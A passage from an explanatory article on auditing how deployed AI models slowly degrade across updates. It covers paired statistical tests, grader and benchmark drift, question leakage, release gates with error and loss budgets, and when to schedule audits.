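| 1.8 points | 0.4 to 3.2 | Yes | No |
| 3.0 points | 1.6 to 4.4 | Yes | No |

In the second row, the audit has found no decline but can't rule out an unacceptable one. In the last row, the decline is real but the audit hasn't proved that it exceeds two points. Proving that with 80% power would take about 9,300 questions if the true decline were 3 points.

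The two standards can lead to very different decisions. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* simulated updates to a model with 32 groups of inputs, one of which had declined slightly more than its tolerance. With 512 examples per group, a rule that blocked only statistically significant harm released the bad update 99.7% of the time. A rule that required proof that every group was within its tolerance released it 2.6% of the time. With only one group, the first rule released the bad update 92.7% of the time. The rate was higher with more groups because the rule corrected for the number of tests by requiring stronger evidence of harm in each one.

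The stricter rule needs no such correction because a bad update has to pass every test, as in Feng and colleagues' first policy. But this also gives good updates more chances to fail.

An audit should report the measured loss with its confidence interval, and pass the model only if the interval's upper end is below the tolerance. If the interval includes the tolerance, the audit should report the result as inconclusive. The auditor can then collect more data, but repeating the test until it passes would bring back the problem of repeated looks. A confidence sequence or an error budget planned in advance avoids this.

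A sound model will sometimes not pass this standard. With 2,000 questions, a flip rate of 15% and no true loss, it would pass about 75% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 4,100 questions. The auditor should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, since otherwise it is easy to pick one that the model happens to meet. *Confidence Is Not a Promise (2026)* used a tolerance of two points because that was the smallest its 2,000-item test could support, and recommends a smaller one where errors do serious harm. If a two-point loss would harm users, it is better to use a larger test.

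It is much harder to show that each separate task has declined by less than two points. With 200 questions in a task, the current model would have to score about 2.5 points *better* than the baseline to show this. Most audits can therefore certify only the overall score, and should publish the wider interval for each task beside it.

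## How can an audit tell a worse model from a changed world?

To separate the two, an auditor runs both the baseline and the current model on old data and on new data. Suppose a company's model answered 90% of users' questions correctly at release, and the current version answers 86% correctly. The company has kept the baseline and a sample of questions from the time of release, so it can fill in all four cells:

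| | Old questions | Today's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 84% |
| Current model | 87% | 86% |

The live score, meaning accuracy on whatever users were asking at the time, has fallen by four points. Yet restoring the baseline would make things worse, because it now gets only 84% right. The updates have also had a cost, since the current model does three points worse than the baseline on the old questions. Each comparison answers a different question:

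| Comparison | Change | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline at release, current model today | −4 | Do users get fewer correct answers than at release? |
| Both models on today's questions | +2 | Would users be better off with the baseline now? |
| Both models on old questions | −3 | Has the model lost abilities it had at release? |
| Baseline on old and today's questions | −6 | How far would accuracy have fallen without any updates? |
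| Current model on old and today's questions | −1 | Does the current model find today's questions harder? |

How much of the four-point fall came from the world depends on which change is counted first. If the change in the world is counted first, it lowered the score by six points and the updates raised it by two. If the updates are counted first, they lowered the score by three points and the change in the world lowered it by one more. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the updates suited the model to today's questions. An auditor should therefore report all four scores.

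A change in the mix of users could produce exactly these figures. Suppose 10% of the old questions were in Spanish and 40% of today's are. The baseline answers 92% of English questions and 72% of Spanish ones correctly, while the current model answers about 87% and 84%. The updates have raised accuracy in Spanish by 12 points and lowered it in English by almost five. Most users still write in English, so the current model is less accurate than the baseline for most users, even though its average accuracy on today's questions is higher.

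The old data can also matter for safety. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a medical imaging model that one hospital trained and then updated with images from another hospital's new scanners. The updated model must still work for the first hospital's patients. TRACE calculates an upper limit on how much accuracy on the old data could have changed, by adding separate allowances for the shift in the data, the difference between the models and sampling error. Because every allowance is positive, effects in opposite directions don't cancel. In the earlier example, the limit would be at least nine points (6 + 2 + 1), three times the actual loss. Such a limit can flag a risky update when correct answers are scarce, but an auditor who has the old questions and their answers should run both models on them instead.

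### Five designs and how they fail

The design that requires the least testing keeps a fixed test set, runs only the current model on it, and compares the result with the baseline's stored score. It would find the three-point loss in the example, as long as the grader, the answer key and the testing software had not changed since release.

Rerunning the baseline on the fixed set removes errors that affect both models equally. But the result still measures performance on past work, and some of the reference answers will go out of date. A model that correctly gives this year's tax rate will be marked wrong, while one that gives the old rate will be marked right. The auditor should correct such reference answers, or drop the questions for both models, before treating a loss as evidence of creep.

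To compare the models on current work, the auditor can give both the same recent questions. This requires correct answers, which may arrive late; a lender, for example, may not know for months whether a borrower will default. The method in *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the number of answers that people have to supply. It starts from the fact that a question on which both models give the same answer adds nothing to the difference in their accuracy, whatever the correct answer is. In the earlier audit of 2,000 questions, both versions were right, and so agreed, on 1,620, so people would need to check at most 380.

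If the models disagree on only 1.5% of questions, their accuracy can't differ by more than 1.5 points, and nobody needs to check the answers. In Balachandran's tests, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. An audit will benefit less often, because a model that has gone through many updates will usually disagree with the baseline more than that. The method also doesn't cover free-form answers that a grader scores, and its guarantee can fail if the questions shift during the test.

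A less obvious weakness of recent questions is that users adapt to the model they have. If people noticed that it had become worse at translation, they may have stopped asking it to translate, so a recent sample would contain few of those tasks, while the old questions would still include them. Timing also matters because one model may be better in winter and the other in summer, as in simulations by Feng and colleagues. With agents, the auditor also has to keep the second model from acting on real systems, because both models might otherwise refund the same customer.

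A company can instead leave a small, randomly chosen share of users on the baseline. Both groups then use their versions over the same period and under the same outside conditions, and the company can measure results that no test set contains, such as whether a customer had to write in again about the same problem. However, different people use the two versions, so the auditor can't compare the versions' answers to the same questions. Some users also have to keep using an old version with known faults. Balachandran considers such tests slow and notes that business measures don't establish whether a model's answers are correct. Over several years, dissatisfied users may leave one group faster than the other, so the company should keep counting those who left.

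The remaining design estimates today's scores from old questions by giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. In the example with two languages, each Spanish question would get a weight of 4 and each English question a weight of two-thirds. This would give exactly 84% for the baseline and 86% for the current model, without any new answers. However, the weighting increases sampling error. A set of 2,000 old questions contains only 200 in Spanish, so after weighting it gives about as precise an estimate as 1,000 unweighted questions.

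Reweighting works only if the questions of each kind and their correct answers are the same as before. It can't represent a topic that is missing from the old set. It can also mislead when the records have changed but the people haven't. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. The study simulated a real fall in listening and, separately, a software fault that recorded no activity for a random half of users. Users looked less active in both cases, but they were more likely to leave only in the first.

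Leest and colleagues then estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. They compared reweighting with "optimal transport", a method that matches today's records to old ones and assumes that the outcomes stayed the same. The table shows the average error of each estimate:

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
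|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption was true. When both things changed, using neither method worked better than using either one. An auditor should therefore check for broken data feeds before reweighting. If a feed is broken, Leest and colleagues suggest reproducing the fault in the old data along with the change in users. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments.

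### Tracking a live model against its starting level

Many companies watch only the live score. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a rigorous way to do so. The method has three steps:

1. Before release, measure the model's error rate on a held-out sample and calculate an upper limit for the true rate.
2. As correct answers arrive for live cases, keep updating a lower limit for the live error rate, taken from a confidence sequence.
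3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance.

If the total false alarm rate is 5%, each limit can have a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The live cases don't all have to come from the same population, because the second limit applies to the average error over all live cases so far.

An alarm under this method means that errors have increased, which is more useful than an alarm for any change in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently raise errors past the limit. Moving the digits did, although a person would have little trouble reading the moved digits. A detector that reacted to any change in the images would have raised an alarm in all three cases.

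The method can be slow, or miss a rise in error altogether. In their simulations, which used 1,000 held-out cases, the upper limit was about 2.5 points above the measured error. In the running example, the measured error at release was 10%, so adding that margin and a two-point tolerance puts the alarm line at 14.5%. The live error is now 14%, so the alarm would normally never sound. With 10,000 held-out cases, the line would be at about 12.8%, and the alarm would eventually sound.

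A long good record can also hide a recent decline. If a model errs on 10% of 10,000 cases and then on 20% of the next 1,000, its average error rate rises only to 10.9%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the guarantee becomes only that false alarms will be at least 20 steps apart on average, so each test needs a much lower rate.

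Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. The method compares the top left cell of the example with the bottom right one, so the difference combines the effects of changes in the world and of the updates. It can also miss creep completely. If easier questions from users raise the live score by five points while updates lower it by four, the score rises by one point. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) makes the same comparison with the starting error, so it has the same limitation. An auditor who also applies the method to the baseline, on the same live cases, can at least see whether an unchanged model's performance would have dropped too.

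### When the grader changes

A change of grader can be mistaken for either kind of decline. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, switching the grader from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that made this switch between years and compared the new scores with last year's stored scores would have seen a large false decline. Having each grader version also score 100 essays with known human scores removed the false decline on average, though any single use could still be off by up to about 13 points in either direction.

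Li uses human scores in a similar way to tell whether the product or the judge has changed. People score a fixed set of answers, called anchors, before monitoring begins. The current judge then scores anchors at regular intervals, mixed in with its normal work. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones changes, the judge must have changed. The method tests for a change in this gap with a running bet like the one in PACE, and uses a second bet to test whether the product's own scores have fallen.

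In experiments with ratings of chatbot answers, Li replaced one Gemini judge with another that was slightly more lenient. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs with 200 anchors and one anchor scored after every five answers, but in only four runs with 50 anchors and one scored after every 20 answers. Li also told a judge to grade more strictly, which made the product appear to get worse. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. With too few anchors, however, the product's alarm can go off long before the cause can be identified from the anchors. In one such test with an artificially harsher judge, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in about four runs out of five.

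If both alarms sound at about the same time, Li's rule is to treat the judge as the cause, even though the product may have declined too. The auditor then has to regrade the answers with a working judge. People also need to rescore the anchors if the company's idea of a good answer changes.

Using one judge for both models cancels out a change in the judge only if the change affects both models' scores equally. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports that Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak research proposals but more lenient on strong ones. A switch like that would widen the score gap between a good baseline and a worse current model, even if neither model's answers had changed. Switching to the Mistral judge that scored nearly all proposals alike would narrow the gap, making almost any two models appear equal.

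The study recommends a different response to each fault. If the new judge is merely harsher or more lenient, the auditor can adjust its scores. If the judge ranks answers differently, it should regrade the old answers. If it can no longer tell good answers from bad ones, the auditor shouldn't use it. About 200 anchor gradings are enough to identify the fault, but the anchors must resemble the real task, because the Mistral judge that failed on research proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

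Auditors often have little reason to hurry to a new judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive versions of the MiniMax judges it tested. But an auditor must switch when the provider withdraws the old judge. During the essay study, for example, one of the 12 graders became unavailable between the Portuguese and the English essays.

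### Leaked and worn-out questions

Pairing does not protect against leakage, which happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Leakage is more likely to affect the current model than the baseline, because the current model has usually been trained more recently. Suppose 10% of the old questions have leaked and the current model gets all of those right. Its score on the old questions rises from 87% to about 88.3%, and the measured loss shrinks from 3 points to 1.7.

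*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a test of 500 programming problems from public software projects. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could recall the original solution or the exact wording of at least some of the problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required an option that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew of the option from the software's release notes.

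Those problems were nearly impossible because the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and 59% had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions for using a different function name. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score at most about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so further gains may reflect memorized solutions more than coding skill.

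*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, calls a test saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. A saturated test can still be useful in an audit, because a fall from 99% to 95% is easy to see. But it can't detect the loss of abilities more advanced than those it tests. If a model learned to solve much harder problems after release and then lost that skill, its score would stay at 99% throughout.

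Adding harder questions solves this problem but changes the scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a person if the model completes it half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a new version of the test with 228 tasks instead of 170, including more than twice as many that take a person at least eight hours. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. The margins of error were wide, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins. Still, anyone who compared a new score with an old one could have mistaken the change in the test for a large gain or loss in the model's ability.

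Successive test sets should therefore share some questions. METR kept 102 tasks unchanged, so results on those tasks can be compared directly. But if each set shares questions only with the one before it, errors add up from one set to the next, as they do with step comparisons. Keeping a core of questions in every set avoids this.

The core will gradually leak, so the auditor also needs a reserve of questions that no model has seen. Ideally, the auditor writes all the questions at once and sets some aside at random, so that used and unused questions differ only in exposure. If the current model beats the baseline on the used questions but not on the unused ones, leakage is the likely reason. This check needs a fairly large reserve. With 2,000 used questions, 500 unused ones and a flip rate of 15%, it would usually detect an effect only if it were about five points or more. Once the auditor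 has sent a reserve question to an outside company's model, the auditor can no longer safely assume that the question is secret.

### Changes in the testing software

The software that runs and scores a test can also change the result. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, tested whether the video model V-JEPA 2 could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as a solid object passing through a wall. They ran each of 506 tests under four settings and classified it by how many of the four answers were correct. Fixing a bug in the scoring code raised accuracy by only 0.2 points but changed the classification of 11 tests.

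Deliberately changing how much of each video the model used as context altered 214 classifications. The number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226, but its accuracy rose by 2.6 points because more tests ended in a tie and the calculation excluded ties. An auditor who had run the baseline with the old software and the current model with the new software would have attributed all these changes to the model. Huo and colleagues recommend giving the testing software its own version number and treating it as part of the system.

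METR also moved to new testing software and checked the effect by running five models on the old tasks with both systems. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software, perhaps because its instructions suited them. The estimate for o3 was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. An auditor can make this comparison only while both systems work, so they have to plan it before switching the old one off.

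### Keeping the baseline runnable and fair

METR's update also shows how hard it is to keep old models available. It produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models in the original set. Some of the rest were no longer public, and others, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to work with the new tools. METR skipped still others because they had been far from the best when they came out.

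A company that owns its model can avoid most of this by storing the whole configuration, including exact version numbers for the tools and the software that runs them. It should also periodically run the stored copy on a few questions with known results, since a missing part is easier to replace after three months than after three years. A company that rents its model can't store the weights, but it can ask the provider to guarantee access for a set period. It can also keep an open model as a second baseline, which at least shows whether the questions have become harder.

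Tools are particularly difficult because many depend on the outside world. A search tool returns different pages each year, and a booking service may have shut down. The auditor can recreate the old conditions by replaying results recorded at the time of release, but the current model may send a request that has no recorded result. Letting both models use today's tools avoids that problem but puts the baseline at a disadvantage, since its developers never prepared it for them.

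Newer facts give the current model a similar advantage. Suppose 10% of today's questions concern events that happened after the baseline's training. If the baseline gets 30% of these right and the current model gets 90%, the current model gains a six-point overall lead from these questions alone. Its actual lead is only two points, so it must do worse on the other questions, where it scores about 86% and the baseline scores 90%.

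Users do benefit from a model's newer facts, but that gain can hide a four-point loss from gradual degradation. An auditor can reveal the loss by scoring questions that depend on newer facts separately from those that don't, or by giving both models the facts each question requires. Over time, fewer questions will be fair to the baseline, which is another reason to use a newer baseline for current tasks and keep the original for tasks that haven't changed.

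The auditor should also save every baseline answer, not only its score. If the baseline stops working, a new grader can still grade its old answers alongside the current model's answers to the same questions. This protects the comparison from changes in the grader, but not from leakage. Saved answers also can't fill the top right cell of the table, because they don't show how the baseline would have answered questions it was never asked.

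## Can stricter approval of each update replace the audit?

There is a good case for replacing the baseline audit with a strict release gate, which would avoid the need to keep an old model runnable for years. A gate stops a bad update before it reaches users, while an audit finds the damage afterwards. When a gate blocks a candidate, nobody has to search through 20 updates for the harmful one. Comparing consecutive versions is also precise because they agree on most questions. And if every update leaves the model at least as good as before, the model can't degrade over a series of updates.

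That last argument holds only if the gate shows that no update made the model worse, but most gates show only that any loss is smaller than the tolerance.

### Labelling only the disagreements

DISCERN, Balachandran's method based on disagreements between models, is one of the strongest of these ordinary gates. It runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same live questions. If their disagreement rate is reliably below the tolerance, the update passes without any labels (correct answers supplied by people).

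Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and DISCERN computes a confidence sequence for the loss. It classifies the update as safe once the whole interval lies below the tolerance, and as a regression once the whole interval lies above zero. A judge model can choose which disagreements people label, because the calculation corrects for each question's chance of selection. A bad judge wastes labels but doesn't make the verdicts unreliable. However, the guarantee fails if the choice depends on the correct answer, as it would if a team labelled a question because a user had complained about the reply.

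Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of models. In 715 pairs, the update changed a simple classifier that worked on stored features of texts, documents or images. The other 70 pairs involved fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With a tolerance of one point, DISCERN caught 98.6% of the deliberately damaged classifiers that had lost at least two points, typically after about 1,000 questions. It raised no false alarms in 2,406 runs with harmless updates. On the language models, it caught about 92%.

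DISCERN also needed few labels. It needed none for 56% of harmless updates. For updates whose disagreement rate was too high to approve without labels, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling every question.

The guarantee is weaker when the questions change during the test. DISCERN's 95% interval should miss the true value at some point in no more than 5% of runs. When Balachandran changed the mix of questions gradually, the interval missed the running average of the true loss in 6.4% of runs. When the mix changed in sudden bursts, it missed in 15.9%. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 questions reduced the misses to 0.01% of these shorter periods for gradual changes and 6.5% for sudden bursts, but each restart throws away the earlier evidence.

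### An error budget is not a loss budget

Balachandran extends DISCERN to a series of updates by dividing a total error budget among their tests. If the budget is 5% and there are 20 updates, each test gets an error rate of 0.25%. The probability that all the verdicts are correct is then at least 95%. If the shares shrink over the series, the budget can cover an unlimited number of updates. Balachandran concludes that this schedule "already rules out bio-creep in the family-wise sense".

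It rules out wrong verdicts. "Safe" means the update lost less than the tolerance, so 20 updates that each lose 0.9 points can all pass a one-point gate and leave the model 18 points worse, even though every verdict is correct. Balachandran's experiments contain updates like this. A classifier retrained on data with 30% of the labels wrong typically lost 0.84 points. Such an update meets both of DISCERN's definitions, since its loss is above zero and below one point. Either verdict would be correct, so whether the update is approved depends on which one the evidence supports first.

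Limiting the total decline takes a loss budget, which divides up the decline itself:

| | Error budget | Loss budget |
|---|---|---|
| What people divide up | The chance of any wrong verdict | The total decline they will accept |
| Total for 20 updates | 5% | 1 point |
| Equal share for each update | 0.25% | 0.05 points |
| Labels per update, compared with giving one update the whole budget | Less than twice as many | About 400 times as many |
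| What probably holds after 20 approvals | Every verdict was correct | The model has lost less than 1 point |

Tightening the tolerance takes far more labels than tightening the error rate because the number of labels grows with the square of 1/tolerance but only with the logarithm of 1/error rate. A tolerance 20 times smaller therefore needs about 400 times as many labels if the disagreement rate stays the same. Growth was slower at first in Balachandran's experiments, where halving the tolerance from two points to one raised the median from 600 labels to 1,015, rather than the 2,400 that squared growth would give. But with a tolerance of half a point, most audits of updates with a moderate disagreement rate had not finished after 60,000 questions. Balachandran also proves that in some cases no method of choosing labels can avoid the squared growth.

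Suppose an update truly loses nothing, its flip rate is 5%, and every disagreement is a flip. By the planning formula for paired tests, showing with 80% power that the loss is below one point takes about 3,100 questions, and people need to label 155 of them. Showing that the loss is below 0.05 points takes about 1.2 million questions and 62,000 labels, and the developer has to repeat this for all 20 updates. A single comparison of version 20 with version 0 can use the full one-point tolerance, so it takes about 15,500 questions and 3,900 labels even if the flip rate has grown to 25%.

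The shares don't have to be equal. For each update, a developer could deduct from the budget only the largest loss that the test can't rule out. An update that changes 0.02% of the answers would then use at most 0.02 points, so a long chain of such updates might fit within the budget. A substantial retraining would not fit, because with 2,000 questions and a flip rate of 5%, even an update with no measured loss would use about 0.8 points.

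Very strict gates also block good updates. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* reports a trial with small networks that read handwritten digits. Further training produced candidates with an average accuracy of 95.4 to 95.7%, compared with 94.8% for the incumbent. The gate required proof that accuracy on each digit had fallen by less than three points, and it rejected every candidate in all five runs. It had only about 36 test images per digit and used a cautious formula, so a candidate would have needed to beat the incumbent by roughly 38 points on every digit, which was impossible because the incumbent was already right about 95% of the time.

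### Accepting only proven improvements

Another way to stop small losses from adding up is to reject every update that causes one. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for systems that learn from data. In 2025, Wu, Yin and colleagues proposed replacing the proof with a statistical test, a method they develop in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2026). A new version replaces the current one only if the test shows that it scores higher.

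The method also divides an error budget among all the tests, including those of rejected candidates. With a total budget of 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that every accepted update is a real improvement, so that the measured score never falls. For that score, it is enough to compare each version with the one before it, because if every version beats its predecessor, the latest beats the original.

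This guarantee has several conditions:

- The score and the population of test questions must stay the same throughout. If users start asking about other things, the proven gains still refer to the old questions.
- Each test needs new random questions, drawn after the developer has fixed the candidate. Otherwise the gate faces the problem that ZayxShawn demonstrated, in which many candidates compete on the same noise.
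- The system must not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the budget remains.

The guarantee also covers only one score. With enough data, a Statistical Gödel Machine that measured the average would accept all ten updates in the earlier arithmetic and formatting example, even though formatting would fall from 95% to 75%. Requiring a proven gain on every task would prevent this, but almost no update would pass.

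Many useful updates don't improve accuracy. A compressed model that is just as accurate and costs half as much would fail a test that requires each update to improve accuracy. The developer could include cost in the score, but then a saving could offset a loss of accuracy, and accuracy could again decline gradually over many updates.

Even real improvements often fail approval. Wu and colleagues simulated series of 40 proposals, about 18 of which were real improvements, with up to 512 observations for each test. They compared their method with a rule that tested every update at a 5% error rate, without a shared budget.

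| Size of the larger gains | Improvements accepted per run, separate 5% tests | Improvements accepted per run, Statistical Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 points | 1.3 | 0.3 |

In return, the share of runs with any mistaken approval fell from about 4% to 0.15%. Nearly all the avoided mistakes were approvals of updates that made no difference, since harmful updates hardly ever passed either rule. The shared budget only partly explains the rejected gains. By the tenth test, the method detected a 10-point gain less than 5% of the time, but even the best possible test with the same data and error rate would have detected it only about 15% of the time.

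In another experiment, Wu and colleagues repeatedly adjusted a program that calculates integrals. When they tested each change on just eight tasks, the program got worse at some point in 76.5% of runs. With the Statistical Gödel Machine, it never got worse in 2,000 runs and ended up solving 77.7% of the tasks instead of 75.8%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. Separate 5% tests gave equally good results with slightly fewer evaluations. The experiments therefore support careful testing of each update more than they support the shared budget.

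A system that accepts only proven gains may also stop changing. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a suitable limit on the evidence from each test, the system will accept only a finite number of updates, although that number could be enormous. Requiring a minimum gain from each update sets a much lower limit. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that such a rule guarantees a total gain of at least the minimum times the number of accepted updates, so with a minimum of one percentage point, a model that starts at 90% can accept at most ten updates before it reaches 100%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine, acknowledges that its gate may reject every change indefinitely. That may suit a research system, but a company that has to cut costs or fix a security problem can't wait for a proven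 gain in accuracy.

### Declaring in advance what an update may change

Usama and Qadir also designed a certificate stating that an update changed at most a certain share of the answers outside its declared scope, such as 5%. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the scope before training, so nobody can change the scope later. The certificate requires no labels, and the developer can stop testing as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

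An update that changes nothing outside its scope can earn a 2% certificate after 451 questions. None of the ordinary medical, legal and news updates to the two main models earned even a 5% certificate. When Usama and Qadir penalized the models during training for departing from their earlier answers, all six updates earned the 5% certificate, after 200 to 1,750 questions.

Unlike DISCERN's verdicts, these certificates can be added up to limit the total change. If the latest model and the original give different answers to a question outside every declared scope, at least one update must have changed that answer outside its own scope. The total share of changed answers, and any drop in accuracy on those questions, therefore can't exceed the sum of the shares for the separate updates. Each certificate gets part of an error budget, which makes it likely that all of them are correct.

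Usama and Qadir calculated this sum for their chain of four penalized updates, along with a limit from comparing the final model directly with the original:

| Answers changed outside all four scopes | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Measured change | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Upper limit from comparing the last model with the original | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Upper limit from adding the four certificates | 12.0% | 17.6% |

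The direct comparison gave a limit less than half as high as the sum of the certificates' limits. Like a sum of step comparisons, this total includes changes that later updates reversed, and it also adds up the allowances for sampling error. The gap widens with every update. If each certificate allows 5%, the total reaches 100% after 20 updates and gives no information about the model.

The certificates also allow any decline inside the declared scopes. The four scopes in this experiment together covered about 41% of the test questions. After a few more updates, most of a model's work could fall within at least one scope.

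Usama and Qadir could not issue a certificate for open-ended chat because of the effect of re-batching, which means processing the messages in groups of a different size. On 2,000 opening messages from real conversations, re-batching altered the substance of 21% of Qwen's replies and 11% of Llama's, although neither model had changed. Group size slightly affects how the computer rounds numbers. Rounding rarely changes a multiple-choice answer, but in a long reply it can change one word, and every later word depends on that one. The effect therefore tends to grow with the length of the answer. It was below 1% for multiple-choice questions, about 5% for short factual answers and 4 to 7% for worked mathematics problems.

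No certificate can guarantee that at most 5 or 10% of replies have changed if the same model's replies vary more than that between runs. Tiny random changes to the weights altered 23 to 28% of replies, and the penalized updates to Qwen altered about as many, so counting changed replies could not distinguish a deliberate update from a random one. Software that gives the same result for any batch size might solve part of this problem.

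Random differences between replies affect an audit of quality less than a count of changed replies. They should make a reply better about as often as worse, so they tend to cancel in the average score, but they can only increase the count. The audit still needs a reliable judge and enough questions to overcome the extra noise. But it can detect a decline in chat, which neither these certificates nor DISCERN can rule out. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a fault in chat replies.

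### Putting the baseline inside the gate

A gate can limit the total loss more efficiently if it makes the same comparison as an audit. Lonkar's gate compares each update with a fixed earlier version on every protected capability. If the tolerance is two points, no approved version should be more than two points below the fixed one, whether there have been five updates or 500. *EvalRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing and repairing models, likewise keeps the original available for every later comparison so that a cumulative decline can be detected despite a series of local gains.

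Lonkar also limits the total loss when people replace the fixed version. The new version must first pass a "bridge test" against the old one, with its own tolerance. The total possible loss is the current tolerance plus the tolerances of all the bridge tests. With a current tolerance of two points and two replacements at half a point each, the latest model can be at most three points below the original. Ordinary updates don't raise this limit. The calculation requires the same measure and the same kind of questions throughout, so it doesn't hold if people replace the fixed version because users' needs have changed.

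Lonkar's gate requires a demanding test at every update. It also checks whether the automatic judge favours each new candidate, by comparing some of the judge's scores with those from a more trusted procedure. In simulations where the judge overrated candidates by 25 points, a gate without this check accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series, while the full gate accepted none. But with an unbiased judge and 5,000 observations for each of the two parts of the test, the full gate accepted only 53% of the updates that brought a true gain of 25 points. With 20,000 observations for each part, it accepted all of them.

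Smaller margins require much more data. For a candidate that clears the required level by one point, Lonkar's planning formula gives about 1.6 million test observations and 6 million for checking the judge, assuming two measures and a margin split equally between the two parts. The formula is deliberately cautious and ignores how often the versions agree, so a better test would need far fewer. Still, a developer who releases weekly updates may prefer to make the precise comparison with the baseline only occasionally, as a separate audit does.

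### Dividing the work between gates and audits

Gates are best at preventing large losses early. DISCERN can usually catch a two-point loss within a few thousand questions, before the update replaces the incumbent, whereas an audit would find it only after users had been affected. Catching losses of 0.05 points at the gate would consume labels that an audit could use far more efficiently to detect the accumulated decline. A gate with a moderate tolerance and an audit with a limit on the total decline therefore make better use of the same labels than a very strict gate alone.

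An audit also tests the assumptions behind the gate. Suppose ten updates each passed with proof that it lost less than 0.2 points. If the gate works, the total loss should be below two points. If the audit finds a loss of at least 2.5 points, something has gone wrong. Perhaps the developer reused test questions, the judge favoured newer models, users' questions changed, or someone altered the system without sending the change through the gate. A stricter tolerance would not reveal any of these faults, because the gate would still use the same questions, judge and procedures.

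## How often should an audit run, and what should follow a decline?

In the running example, each update lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. An audit with 2,000 questions has about a 68% chance of detecting the accumulated loss after five updates and a 97% chance after ten. Waiting makes the decline easier to detect, but users get more wrong answers in the meantime. If they ask a million questions between updates, the decline will have caused about 45,000 extra wrong answers by the sixth update and 165,000 by the eleventh.

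An early audit can therefore be worthwhile even though it is more likely to miss the decline. If the company audits after five updates and again after ten, and repairs the model as soon as it finds a loss, the expected number of extra wrong answers is about 83,000, half as many as with the later audit alone. The company would need about 5,300 questions to have a 97% chance of detecting the loss after only five updates.

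### What should trigger an audit

The simplest approach is to audit on a fixed schedule. An audit every three months will also cover changes that nobody recorded as updates, such as a provider replacing a rented model. But a team that releases weekly would make about 13 updates between audits, and a team that releases once a year would mostly be auditing an unchanged model.

Counting updates fits the way small losses add up, although it treats a new line in the system prompt the same as a full retraining. Some evidence suggests that long series of changes deserve extra attention. In *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents maintained software through up to 20 rounds of changes. With 12 of the 20 models, the agents broke working features more often in later rounds, and with 11, each breakage tended to be smaller. These are narrow majorities, but a release gate is most likely to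 let through frequent small losses.

A developer could instead audit whenever the updates' combined loss could have reached the total limit. If the gate allows each update to lose up to one point and the total limit is two points, the developer would audit after every second update. Adding up the measured losses would be unreliable, because an update is more likely to pass the gate when its score is high by chance, which makes the losses look too small.

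Another trigger for an audit is the share of questions that the current model and the baseline answer differently. Measuring this share doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer can do it after every update and run a full audit when the share reaches, say, 10%. Good updates also change answers, so a high share is a reason to audit but not evidence of a decline.

User complaints can reveal faults that no test covers, as they did with Anthropic's coding assistant. They are less useful for detecting slow degradation, because few users will remember how the model behaved a year ago. Complaints can also rise when the model hasn't changed, since people may come to expect more.

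These triggers work best together. A company might audit after five updates or three months, whichever comes first, and sooner if complaints or changed answers pass a set level. The limit on the overall chance of a false alarm has to cover the extra audits too.

### Adding up weak evidence

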